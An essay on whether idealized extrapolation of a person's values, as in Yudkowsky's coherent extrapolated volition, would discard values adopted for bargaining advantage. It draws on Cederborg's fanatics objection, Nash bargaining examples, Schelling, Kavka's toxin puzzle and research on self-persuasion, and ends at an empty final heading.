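# Would Idealized Extrapolation of a Person's Values Remove Commitments Adopted for Bargaining Advantage?

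## Extrapolated volition and the reward for holding demanding values

A person's extrapolated volition is what she would want if she knew more, reasoned better and were more like the person she wishes to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed in 2004 that an extremely powerful AI should act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated volitions have in common. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

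Extrapolated volition is attractive because nobody has to write down the right values in advance. But people's wishes may still conflict after everyone has learned and reflected, and then the AI needs a rule for combining them. Some proposed rules work like bargaining, which often favors people who are hard to satisfy. An AI that can read minds would detect someone pretending to be hard to satisfy, but a person could actually acquire a demanding value because people who hold one get more. It is an open question whether idealization would remove such a value or keep it as her own.

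### The diamond, and what CEV adds to it

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces volition with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him.

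The case is easy because knowing where the diamond is would change Fred so little. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to that person. At short distance, the person would agree as soon as they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument first. At long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible. He also uses "spread" for unpredictability in a person's extrapolated wishes and "muddle" for contradictions among them.

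CEV applies the idea to everyone at once. Its 2004 formula has eight clauses:

- *Knew more*: the AI corrects mistaken beliefs, as with the diamond.
- *Thought faster*: the AI works out what people would prefer after more thought, and also after better thought.
- *Were more the people we wished we were*: if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes to be free of hatred, the AI asks what he would want with the hatred reduced.
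- *Had grown up farther together*: the AI models people talking to and influencing one another, since nobody forms her values alone in a padded cell.
- *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges*: where humanity's course depends on choices people have yet to make, the AI keeps the options open.
- *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere*: the AI acts where wishes reinforce each other, and it takes their strength into account as well as their number.
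- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated*: a person's volition includes only those desires that she would want it to include.
- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted*: the procedure may rewrite or replace itself, if that is what people would want.

Each person's extrapolation includes learning, thinking, self-improvement and a test of whether she wants a given desire to count. If any part of CEV removes a value that she acquired for advantage, it is probably one of these. The advantage itself comes from the coherence clause, which concerns how different people's wishes combine.

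### How strength of conviction buys influence

Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%, so he was not proposing a majority vote. Coherence on a question rises as more people agree and as individuals back their wishes "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". He also thought it should take less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to have it steer humanity into one particular future.

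There is a good reason to count how strongly people hold their values, because a rule that counted only the number of people would give a small group with strong values nothing. Yudkowsky's later account of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of animal-rights activists. Most people would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that cares a great deal should be able to prevent it, and should not feel that it has to seize control of the AI first.

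The same rule rewards people for caring more than they did before. Yudkowsky came close to this point in 2004, when he wrote that he would enjoy knowing that the extrapolation had taken his own choices into account, but not in a way "that would tempt me to manipulate my extrapolated vote to childishly chosen ends". So far as he had a safeguard, it was that a person who cannot see how her choices affect the result does not know which choices to distort. This protection weakens as the rule for combining wishes becomes more exact, and the later account outlines such a rule.

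It draws on the "parliamentary model", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for a different problem, being unsure which ethical theory is correct. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament who can trade influence on matters they care little about for influence on matters they care about a lot. In CEV, the delegates represent people's extrapolated volitions.

The most important rule is that delegates must bargain as if a random draw would decide the vote, so that a position with 1% of the votes would have a 1% chance of winning outright. The draw never takes place, but it sets the no-deal outcome, which is what each party would get if bargaining failed and therefore what each offer has to beat. Here that outcome is a lottery in which one randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. Without some such rule, a narrow but solid majority could ignore everyone else.

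### Cederborg's fanatics

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed how badly this can go. He assumes, in CEV's favor, that all the problems of extrapolating a human mind are solved and that each person has a delegate who represents her perfectly. The delegates vote once, on what kind of successor AI to build.

A tiny number of the billions of people represented are fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to inflict the worst punishment it can devise on them. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the worst punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. Since their delegates must act as though a few votes carried a real chance of winning, they will vote for the worst punishment unless they get a better offer. The heretics' delegates must take that chance just as seriously. If the worst punishment is bad enough, even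 a very small probability of it is worse for them than the near-certainty of the lesser one, so most of them agree to vote for the lesser punishment. The fanatics then get most of what they wanted, even though almost everyone in the parliament opposed them.

The lesser punishment can still be severe. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10<sup>15</sup> minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10<sup>15</sup> subjective years. The deal still goes through as long as the AI can think of something far worse to serve as the maximum. The mechanism doesn't depend on such large numbers. A later reviewer of the post suggested that five people dividing cake and spankings could reach a bad result in the same way if one of them were a sadist.

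Yudkowsky accepted the objection. In a note added to his account in 2023, Yudkowsky put it in simpler figures. Suppose that 1% of people would prefer to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, with nothing at all as the zero point. If bargaining fails, the other 99% face a 1% chance of Hell, worth −100, and at best a 99% chance of Heaven, worth +1. Their expected value is

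0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give up the entire future in return for a promise of no harm, so the 1% can demand exactly that. If Hell is *h* times as bad as Heaven is good, a group needs about 1/(*h* + 1) of the population to take everything. That is just under 1% when *h* is 100, and about one person in a million when *h* is a million. This is why Cederborg could make his group of fanatics as small as he liked.

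Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiation. Cederborg's remedy was to give each person a say over which preferences about her the AI adopts.

Cederborg stipulated that the fanatics hold a "non strategic, normative, position", and Yudkowsky's people likewise want their Hell "as a genuine preference rather than a strategic negotiating baseline". Without this condition, a reader might reply that the fanatics are bluffing and that a mind-reading AI would notice. Cederborg also assumed that extrapolation has already taken place and gone perfectly, so his story starts after the stage at which reflection might have changed what the fanatics want. That was reasonable for testing the bargaining rule, but it leaves open where the fanatics' preference came from.

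Philosophers distinguish terminal values, which a person holds for their own sake, from instrumental values, which she holds only for what they bring about. Someone who threatens Hell to win concessions values the threat instrumentally. She would have no use for it if she learned that the AI could see she would never carry it out. Someone raised to believe that heretics deserve eternal torment may value that torment terminally. A third person might see that the parliament rewards fanatics, set out to become one, and succeed. Her preference would then be genuine by both Cederborg's and Yudkowsky's standards, even though she adopted it for bargaining advantage. Yudkowsky knew that strategy could distort an extrapolation, and elsewhere in the same account he tells the AI to delete certain strategic concerns from the people it models, but neither he nor Cederborg discusses her case.

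### Ana, Ben and the valley

Hell is an awkward example because its stakes outweigh every other consideration. A dispute over land shows the same incentive with more ordinary stakes.

Ana and Ben have to divide a valley of 100 hectares. If they fail to agree, each gets nothing. Both simply want land, and they value every hectare equally. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that parties to this kind of bargain should choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over no deal. He derived this solution from a few conditions, including that parties in identical positions should get identical treatment and that they should not leave any mutual gain unclaimed. If Ana receives *x* hectares, Ben receives 100 − *x*, and the product *x*(100 − *x*) is greatest at *x* = 50, so they split the valley evenly.

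Suppose now that Ana comes to regard any share under 70 hectares as no better than no deal. She counts her gains from 70, and the product becomes

(*x* − 70)(100 − *x*).

It equals zero at 70 and at 100 and peaks halfway between them, at 85, so Ana gets 85 hectares and Ben gets 15. Nothing about Ben has changed, and he accepts because 15 hectares are still better than none. For any threshold *t*, Ana's share is (100 + *t*)/2, so each hectare she adds to her threshold brings her half a hectare more.

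Ana has gained 35 hectares by the standard she had before the change, when she just wanted land, and that is her reason to acquire the value. Cara, who was raised to hold the same value and never thought about bargaining, would also get 85 hectares in Ana's place.

Ana would not have gained by simply caring more about every hectare. If she had cared ten times as much, the product would have been ten times as large at every possible division, and its peak would have stayed at 50. Nash's solution differs in this respect from Yudkowsky's 2004 rule, under which stronger feeling counts directly. Yudkowsky has never committed CEV to Nash's formula. Because its arithmetic is easy to check, the formula stands in here for the many bargaining rules that give more to a party who is harder to satisfy.

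The figure of 85 depends on exactly what Ana's new value is. If she is indifferent among all shares under 70, so that 10 hectares and 60 hectares are both worth nothing to her, Ben has a better offer, which is to toss a coin for the whole valley. Ana would have an even chance of 100 hectares, which is 30 above her threshold, so her expected gain would be 15, the same as from 85 hectares for certain. Ben's expected share would rise from 15 hectares to 50. Nash's theory allows such lotteries and would select this one, bringing Ana's average share back to 50. To keep her 85, she has to regard a small share as worse than no deal, and worse the smaller it gets. If her gain is *x* − 70 for every share *x*, the coin toss is worth half of 30 plus half of −70, or −20, and she refuses it. The example assumes this stronger form of her value.

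The strategy also works for only one party at a time. If Ben acquires a threshold of 70 too, he and Ana need 140 hectares but have only 100. No division leaves both better off than no deal, so each gets nothing. In an ordinary negotiation, Ana could try to adopt her threshold first and let Ben see that she had, which would give him a reason to stay moderate. If an AI extrapolates everyone's values at the same moment, people get no such warning. Many might harden their demands separately, each hoping that the others had not.

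The no-deal outcome also determines which values are worth acquiring. Suppose the random dictator applies to the valley, so that if talks fail, a coin toss decides which of the two gets all of it. Ben can then expect 50 hectares without an agreement, so he has no reason to accept 15. Ana gains nothing from her threshold, but she would gain from spite. Suppose she has no threshold but has come to like a ruined valley very slightly more than owning all of it, and that the ruin would be as bad for Ben as owning the whole valley would be good. If she wins the toss, she will ruin the valley. For Ben, the toss is then worth half of 100 plus half of −100, which is zero, while Ana can still expect about 50. Maximizing (*x* − 50)(100 − *x*), where *x* is Ana's share, gives her 75 hectares.

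Ana in that last version resembles Cederborg's fanatics on a smaller scale. Giving up the random dictator, as Yudkowsky recommends, would remove the reward for her spite but not the reward for the threshold, which appears when failure to agree leaves both sides with nothing. To remove every such reward by changing the no-deal outcome, a designer would have to find an outcome that nobody could exploit by acquiring a value, and neither Yudkowsky nor Cederborg proves that one exists.

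### Opinion of CEV since 2025

Yudkowsky has had doubts about CEV from the start. In the 2004 paper, he declared parts of it obsolete two days after writing them and said he might scrap CEV altogether the following year. He revised the rules about coherence and influence, among other parts. He came to think these rules might belong in a later arrangement chosen by humanity, since compromise built into the first version could be hard to remove. He kept the proposal but narrowed its use. In the later account, he calls CEV far too hard a target for anyone's first attempt at a smarter-than-human AI, which should be a more limited system that carries out particular tasks. In the 2023 note he went further, writing that people of ordinary human intelligence probably should not try to implement CEV at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

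He and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe CEV as "our own stab" at the question of whose values a superintelligence should serve. They would extrapolate all living humans because they think disagreeing parties could most easily agree on that group, though they don't claim it is ideal. Where deep moral disagreement remains, they would have the AI look for higher-level principles that people share. They don't mention a parliament, so the rule for disagreements that those principles don't settle seems less definite in 2025 than it was before Cederborg's objection. They also say that CEV may be the wrong approach, and that debating it now is mostly a distraction from preventing the construction of an AI that nobody knows how to aim at any goal.

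Cederborg (2025) broadens his criticism in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, arguing that the problem lies in the idea of an AI that does what a group wants, however its builders define what the group wants.

According to the topic page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2026) on LessWrong, the forum where most discussion of CEV takes place, people now often use the term for what an idealized version of a single person, rather than a group, would want. Habryka (2026) uses it in this sense in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, which argues that even a dictator's extrapolated wishes would probably produce a good future, and a much better one than inhuman values would. Much of his case is that rulers do cruel things because they have to in order to stay in power, so a ruler who had everything he wanted and no rivals to fear would no longer have that reason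 to be cruel.

Habryka expects cruelty that a ruler adopted for advantage to disappear once the advantage is gone. This is plausible if the cruelty stayed instrumental. A commenter on the essay brought up religious zealots who want there to be people in Hell. Habryka answered that it would take a very strong commitment to go on believing in Hell while knowing everything. The commenter replied that the zealot might no longer need the belief. He could have come to want Hell for its own sake, as part of his picture of a just world, and he would then still want it after learning that there is no God.

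Nobody in the exchange had evidence about how often this happens. In the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to Habryka, one participant guessed that around 1% of people have more sadism than empathy once they are free of outside pressure. Yudkowsky's arithmetic happens to use the same share, but the commenter's figure is a guess, and a tendency to sadism falls well short of a considered preference for Hell. Another participant had argued that tastes and hatreds rest on hidden beliefs about what they will bring, and change when those beliefs do. Asked how to tell a person's true terminal values from her instrumental ones in that case, he said he didn't know.

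## Bluffs, binding resolutions and acquired values

Ana's demand for 70 hectares could rest on a lie, on a binding promise or on what she really cares about. People call all of these strategic commitments, but an argument that idealization would expose a lie does not show that it would remove a value. Four versions of Ana keep the possibilities apart:

- The bluffer says she must have 70 hectares but would take 50. She just wants land, as she always has.
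- The resolver also just wants land, but she has bound herself to refuse any share under 70.
- The convert has come to value the valley for itself. She holds it sacred and would rather nobody had it than sign most of it away. She is glad to feel this way only because it gets her a larger share.
- The settled convert took up the same value for the same purpose, but she would want to go on holding it even if the advantage disappeared.

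The comparison is Cara, who grew up with the value and holds it exactly as the two converts do.

A mind-reading AI would see through the bluffer, and under Nash's rule she would get 50 hectares.

### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) explained why anyone would want to be a resolver. Suppose a buyer and a seller both prefer any price within some range to no sale. At any price in that range, at least one of them would have accepted a worse one, and the other knows it, so neither has a reason to stop there. Schelling thought people often break this deadlock by "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". If the buyer can no longer raise his offer, the seller has to take it or lose the sale. Schelling later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he thought of the idea in graduate school while reading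 reviews of a book on game theory, though not the book itself, and then saw it used for years in foreign-aid negotiations.

Schelling's main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. It is easier to convince a seller of something true than of something false, so the buyer does best to make it true that he won't pay more. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the house would then be worth only $16,000 to him. Schelling dismissed this as unprofitable, because the buyer ends up no better off than if he had paid the higher price. A better method is a bet in which the buyer must give a third party $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then see that a price of $16,500 would cost the buyer $21,500 in all, more than the house is worth to him.

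The bet makes the buyer a resolver, since he wants the same things as before and has only made it expensive to give way. Moving the business is closer to a conversion, because it changes what the house is worth to him. But the move leaves him worse off by his original values, because he gives up a short trip to work. Ana's conversion gets her 35 more hectares of land, which is a gain by her original values. Ana's new reverence also ranks 85 hectares above 50, so she has no cause to regret the change afterwards.

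The resolver gets less than the convert from the same threshold, even if the AI respects her binding. Her gain from *x* hectares is still *x*, so the AI maximizes *x*(100 − *x*) among shares of 70 or more. The product falls after 50, so the best remaining share is 70. The convert gets 85 because her threshold changes how much she gains from every deal, whereas the resolver's threshold only rules some deals out. To get 85, the resolver would have to bind herself to refuse anything less than 85.

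An AI that acts on people's extrapolated volitions might not respect the binding, since the resolver's wishes are the same as the bluffer's. Schelling also pointed out a weakness in bets like the buyer's. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. If everyone with an interest joins the negotiation, the range of possible prices is the same as it was before the bet. CEV would include everyone. If Ana had bet a neighbor that she wouldn't accept less than 70 hectares, the AI would represent the neighbor too, and he would lose nothing by calling off the bet for a small payment.

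If Ana changes her own character, nobody can buy her out of the change. Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man, and that truly vengeful people are best placed to threaten revenge. When the other side can read minds, only being obstinate helps. He also thought that people find it easier to commit to a principle than to a number. A union can hardly treat an hourly wage of exactly $2.07½ as sacred, but it can insist on a principle that leads to that figure, such as matching the cost of living. For the same reason, believing "this valley is sacred" helps Ana more than believing "I must have 70 hectares".

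In one of Schelling's cases, union officials want $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they stir up their members until the members would consider them incompetent for accepting much less than $2. The officials can then no longer settle for less, which makes them resolvers. The members aren't bargaining tactically and simply think they deserve $2. They resemble Cara more than Ana, although they acquired their view through somebody else's bargaining strategy.

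### The toxin puzzle

Recognizing that firmness would be advantageous is not enough to make a person firm. Kavka (1983) showed why in *The Toxin Puzzle*, in which an eccentric billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention at midnight. If she has it, the money is in her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink the toxin, and she is free to change her mind.

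She plans to earn the money by intending to drink and then changing her mind after midnight, but a person with that plan doesn't intend to drink. She considers giving herself a separate reason to drink, perhaps by agreeing to give all her money to a political party she dislikes if she doesn't. The contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink the toxin.

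Kavka's explanation is that intentions depend on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. He concluded that people cannot intend whatever they want, just as they cannot believe whatever they want.

Ana has the same trouble if she tries to become a resolver by willpower alone, with the AI in place of the brain scanner. Being disposed to refuse 60 hectares would benefit her, but if someone offered her 60, she would have every reason to accept, and she knows it now. Her case is easier in one respect, because she would have to carry out her resolution only if it failed to get her the 70 hectares. Kavka had discussed such conditional intentions in an earlier article on deterrence, and he thought that similar conclusions held for conditional and unconditional intentions. He allowed one exception,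 for people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. If Ana were like that, she could bind herself, but she would then care about something besides land.

Other philosophers have asked whether it can be rational to carry out an intention because it was rational to form it. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticizes attempts by David Gauthier and Edward McClennen to solve the puzzle this way. Their dispute is about what an ideal reasoner would do, and an ordinary person might fail to form the intention whichever side is right.

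Kavka's diagnosis may also be too simple. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, imagines that Fred arranges for the toxin to be in his usual afternoon tea and for himself to have forgotten about it by then. Before he forgets, Fred can intend to drink the toxin unknowingly tomorrow, though he has no reason to drink it. He breaks the billionaire's rule against forgetting, so he wins nothing, but his case shows that a person can intend to do something without having a reason to do it. Fred's brother Ted knows that an evil genius will make him drink any nonfatal toxin that comes near him. Since he will be ill anyway, Ted decides he might as well intend to drink the toxin and collect the million.

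Unlike other people, Ted expects to drink the toxin. Mele therefore considers another explanation of the puzzle, that people can't intend to do something they believe they probably won't do. If this is right, Ana can't sincerely resolve to refuse 60 hectares while she expects to take them. On both Kavka's and Mele's accounts, she should first change something other than her intention, such as what she would lose by giving way or how much she cares about the valley.

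Values differ from intentions in that a person can want something while planning to stop wanting it, but cannot intend to drink the toxin while planning to change her mind. A smoker may crave a cigarette on the day she signs up for a course to cure the craving. Similarly, the convert can sincerely hold the valley sacred on the day the AI consults her and hope that she will no longer do so by spring.

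Her position is still awkward. While she holds the valley sacred, she has a reason to keep doing so, because a later Ana who just wanted land might bulldoze the shrines. If she takes that reason seriously, she may become a settled convert. She may also go on like the smoker, with a strong value she would be happy to lose.

### Reasons for a value and reasons for having it

Ana and Kavka's millionaire share a difficulty that philosophers call the problem of the wrong kind of reason. In *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, Hieronymi (2005) illustrates it with a murder. The butler's desire for revenge is a reason to believe he did it. Now suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly against him, and you are a terrible liar. Believing him guilty would save your life, which also seems to be a reason to believe it, but it has no bearing on whether he did it. Derek Parfit called reasons like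 the butler's motive "object-given" and reasons like the mob's threat "state-given", because the threat concerns the state of believing and not the butler.

Ana has an object-given reason to hold the valley sacred, because her ancestors are buried there. She also has a state-given reason, because holding it sacred brings her 35 more hectares.

Hieronymi thinks these labels don't separate the two kinds cleanly. Suppose you are hiring someone to run a propaganda campaign, and one candidate has made you feel that it would be good to believe in her. That is a fact about the belief, but it is also evidence that she would do the job well. Similarly, if Ana thought that the valley rewards those who revere it, she might take the extra hectares as a sign that it is sacred. This would be a bad reason, but it would still be about the valley.

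Hieronymi therefore asks which question a reason helps to answer. Someone who asks whether the butler did it, and decides that he did, thereby believes it. If she decides only that it would be good to believe he did it, she has formed an opinion about the belief and may want to hold it, but she doesn't yet. In Hieronymi's view, people can't form a belief directly for a reason like the mob's threat. They can only take steps to bring the belief about.

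If valuing works in the same way, which Hieronymi thinks likely, the 35 hectares can lead Ana only to believe that it would be good to hold the valley sacred. She would then have a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have, but she would still just want land.

To get any further, Ana needs indirect means. Persson, in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, recalls Blaise Pascal's advice to people who want to believe in God for the sake of the reward. They can't simply decide to believe, but they can act as if they believed and attend mass. Persson adds that they can look for evidence for the belief and suppress evidence against it. Ana could keep the valley's festivals, move in with people who revere it and avoid anyone who might argue her out of it. The billionaire's contract rules out hypnosis and forgetting, but Ana has signed no such contract, so she can use those too. Whether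 such methods produce a real conversion is a psychological question. They take time, though, and until they work she has only a plan to acquire the value.

Philosophers also disagree about whether state-given reasons are reasons for the attitude itself. Their standard example, from Roger Crisp, is a demon who will torture you unless you desire a saucer of mud. Sceptics say the threat is a reason to want the desire, or to try to acquire it, but not a reason to desire the mud. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that it is also a reason to desire the mud. The blog post *Rational Irrationality and Act/Attitude Asymmetries* (2010) quotes their argument that the reward depends on the desire itself, not on wanting to have it or trying to have it.

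Persson sides with the sceptics. He changes the story so that the demon demands the desire on Friday of next week. The threat then gives you a reason today to want to have that desire on Friday, but no reason to want any mud today. In his view, something is strictly a reason for an attitude only if a person could respond to it directly by forming that attitude and see the response as justified. The threat justifies wanting to desire mud, but it leads to the desire for mud only indirectly.

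The bargaining rule gives Ana the extra land for holding the value, not for trying to hold it, which is the feature Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen stress. If they are right, the 35 hectares are a reason to hold the valley sacred, even for someone who sees no other reason to. If Persson is right, the land is only a reason to want to hold it sacred. The difference would matter to a procedure that kept only the values a person had reason to hold. It matters little to Ana's practical problem, because she may be unable to acquire a value by thinking about her reason for holding it.

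The distinction between the two kinds of reason also doesn't separate all five cases. Hieronymi points out that it doesn't apply to ordinary actions. The bluffer's lie is an ordinary action, and getting more land is an ordinary reason for it. The resolver's advantage is a reason to intend to refuse 60 hectares, but not a reason to refuse them. If she bets that she will refuse, she does have a reason to refuse, because she would lose her stake if she accepted.

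The convert, the settled convert and Cara can all defend their reverence by talking about the valley. The convert would mention advantage only if someone asked whether she is glad to have this reverence, and it is a good answer to that question, so she need not have the wrong kind of reason for anything. The settled convert would answer the same question by talking about the valley, as would Cara if it ever occurred to her to ask it. A rule against wrong-kind reasons would apply to someone who held the valley sacred purely because doing so was advantageous, but Hieronymi thinks that nobody can form a belief that way.

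### Why Ana began and why she goes on

Hieronymi distinguishes asking for a person's reasons for an attitude from asking how she came to have it or why she brought it about. The settled convert will talk about the graves when asked why she reveres the valley, and about the land deal when asked how her reverence began. Both answers can be true, and the second does not show that the first is a pretense.

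A person can also start making a demand sincerely and continue it for bargaining advantage. Cara might lose her reverence at forty but keep demanding 70 hectares because the demand works. She would then be bluffing, even though she acquired the value innocently as a child.

Yudkowsky's post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes the difference more exact by describing a simple decision-maker with a set of possible actions and outcomes, a score for each outcome, and an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Someone whose sister has pneumonia gives her penicillin because it raises her chance of living from 0.3 to 0.9. If he came to believe that it would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. Instrumental values change when the estimates do, but terminal values are in the scores, which new estimates don't affect.

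Suppose each of the five learns that the AI will ignore all thresholds, which changes what they expect a demand to bring. The bluffer stops making her demand, and the resolver tries to get out of her binding resolution. The convert still ranks a small share of the valley below no deal, so she would still refuse 60 hectares, but she now wishes she could stop caring. The settled convert and Cara carry on as before.

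The decision-maker has no record of how its scores arose, so the settled convert and Cara could have identical scores. We can object to the convert's value by pointing to her present attitude, since she would be glad to lose it. Any objection to the settled convert's value that doesn't apply equally to Cara's has to rest on the value's history.

Actual people often don't know that history. Yudkowsky doubts that the brain keeps a full record of how it acquired its values, and he compares reconstructing that history to error-prone archaeology. If Ana took up the valley's cause ten years ago, she may well remember the festivals but not the land deal.

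## How a bargaining tactic becomes a value held for its own sake

Ana can't come to revere the valley simply by seeing that reverence would benefit her, but she may still come to revere it. People who take up a cause for its advantages sometimes find, years later, that they would keep it without them. This is hardening, the change from holding a commitment for its advantage to holding it for its own sake. It could turn a bluffer into a believer, or a convert into a settled convert, without either of them planning it. There is good evidence that people's beliefs shift toward the side they argue or bargain for, but much less evidence about whether what they value for its own sake shifts too.

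### The miser and the sailor

John Stuart Mill gave the classic account of how a means becomes an end in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He observed that money is in itself no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and that people at first want it only for what it buys. But they come to associate it with so many satisfactions that they want the money itself, and a miser would rather have it than spend it. Mill needed this account because he held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, and critics objected that some people want to be virtuous for virtue's sake. He replied that virtue starts as a means to happiness and becomes part of it, so a person who loves virtue can no longer be fully happy without it.

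Mill didn't think that beginning as a means made a value suspect. In his view, the miser came to love money in the same way that the virtuous person came to love virtue. The difference is that love of money often makes people harmful to others, while love of virtue makes them good for others.

He also described a change that is easy to confuse with a new value. Someone who has pursued a purpose for a long time may keep pursuing it, and wanting it, only out of habit. If Ana has demanded 70 hectares at every negotiation for twenty years, she may keep naming the figure without thinking about it. She might drop the demand as soon as someone asked her what it was for.

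The psychologist Gordon Allport named this process the "functional autonomy" of motives in 1937. Many psychologists of his time explained adult motives by tracing them to a few basic drives or to early childhood. Allport thought the connection was often only historical, meaning that the earlier motive had produced the later one but no longer sustained it. For example, a man who went to sea to earn his living may still long for it years later, when he is a wealthy banker with no need of a sailor's wages.

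The settled convert's reverence has the same relation to the land deal. But naming the change doesn't explain how a motive outlasts its reward, or why so many other motives disappear when the reward stops. The sailor's case is also ambiguous. Years at sea may have given him a love he would not otherwise have had, or he may have been someone who would have loved the sea from the first day, and the job merely put him on a ship. If Ana joins the valley's festivals for show and discovers that she loves them, her strategy may only have led her to something that suited her all along.

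In *A Structural Model of Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), Arie Kruglanski and colleagues propose that people enjoy an activity for its own sake to the extent that the activity and its goal have fused in their minds, so that doing the activity feels like attaining the goal. This fusion is stronger when the activity and goal often occur together, when the activity serves that goal and few others, when the two resemble each other, and when the reward follows quickly.

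By these standards, a single bargain run by an AI is unlikely to harden anyone's commitment, because it happens only once and the hectares may come years after Ana starts attending festivals. A politician whose supporters cheer every time he refuses a compromise is much more likely to start enjoying refusal. So applause from people who already revere the valley may do more to harden Ana's commitment than the land does. However, the theory was built to explain why people enjoy activities such as exercise and work, and Ana could enjoy defending the valley without wanting it preserved when nobody is watching. The theory also doesn't imply that a fused motive would survive the loss of its goal, as Allport claimed the sailor's motive did.

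### People who argue themselves into a position

Ana will also have to defend her demand, and defending a position changes the defender's own opinion of it. William von Hippel, a psychologist, and Robert Trivers, a biologist, proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A liar has to keep both the truth and the lie in mind, and nerves may give him away. Someone who believes his own story avoids both problems. If that is right, sincerity helps more when the audience is better at spotting liars, and an AI that reads minds would be better at this than any other audience.

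*Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), a blog post by two economists about their own work, describes a laboratory experiment. Participants took an intelligence test and bet on how well they had done, which gave them a reason to report what they really believed. Those who knew they would have a chance to earn money by persuading others of their ability were more confident, though the effect was small, about 6 percentage points in a sample of 688. When the experimenters raised some participants' confidence, those participants became more persuasive in both what they said and how they said it.

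The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from debating. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The rules assign each team a side of the motion at random, so any difference between the two sides' opinions must come from the assignment. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, then filled in one survey just before they spoke and another after the debate, which lasted about an hour.

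The survey measured belief in facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, for example, debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. The survey also measured confidence in the case itself by asking debaters to estimate the chance that the side proposing the motion would win most of the debates in the other rooms. Because this question left out their own room, it didn't measure their opinion of their own speaking. Prizes rewarded accuracy on both estimates. Finally, debaters divided real money between a neutral charity and one with a stake in the motion, such as a campaign for free movement.

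| Gap between the two sides | From assigned side, before the debate | From assigned side, after the debate | From the debater's own politics, before the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts (0–100) | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Confidence in the case (0–100) | 5.9 | 7.9 | no clear gap |
| Donation (nine steps) | 0.1, not distinguishable from zero | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Spending fifteen minutes preparing to argue a randomly assigned side affected debaters' factual beliefs more than their own politics did. Hearing the other side for an hour didn't clearly reduce the effect, although debaters could list more opposing arguments afterward. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference either. More experienced debaters' factual beliefs shifted about half as much as the others', but their confidence shifted just as much. The debate judges predicted the effect, so it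 persists in a community that knows about it.

Donations matter most for Ana's case because they come closest to showing what the debaters cared about, but the effect on them was the weakest. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version of the paper that covered only the first two competitions, reported that debaters had become more willing to give to causes on their side. At the two later competitions, which took place online, this effect was absent before the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters paid less attention to the donation question, which was the last and most complicated. Even so, before the debate, the debaters' existing politics affected their donations about four times as much as the side they had drawn. A small change in donations could also come from a change of belief. Someone who has just persuaded herself that free movement does more good than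 she thought will give more to a campaign for it, without valuing anything new.

The researchers could follow the debaters only until the next day, when about 80% of the effect on factual beliefs remained. The effect outlasted the debate, but a day is much shorter than the sailor's lifelong attachment.

Part of the cause seems to be that debaters prepared unevenly. On average, they thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other, and then didn't allow for having searched harder for arguments on their own side. The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs, 44% of the effect on confidence and 58% of the effect on donations. This explanation fits Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory, a rival to von Hippel and Trivers's, that people reason mainly to persuade others and convince themselves as a by-product. But debaters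 whose beliefs already happened to suit their side got slightly better scores from the judges, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect. That result was only marginally significant and is consistent with both theories.

Over years of preparing her case, Ana might well come to overestimate how old the graves are or how much the valley's people would suffer if they lost it. Her reverence would then depend partly on those beliefs.

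### A reward that explains too much

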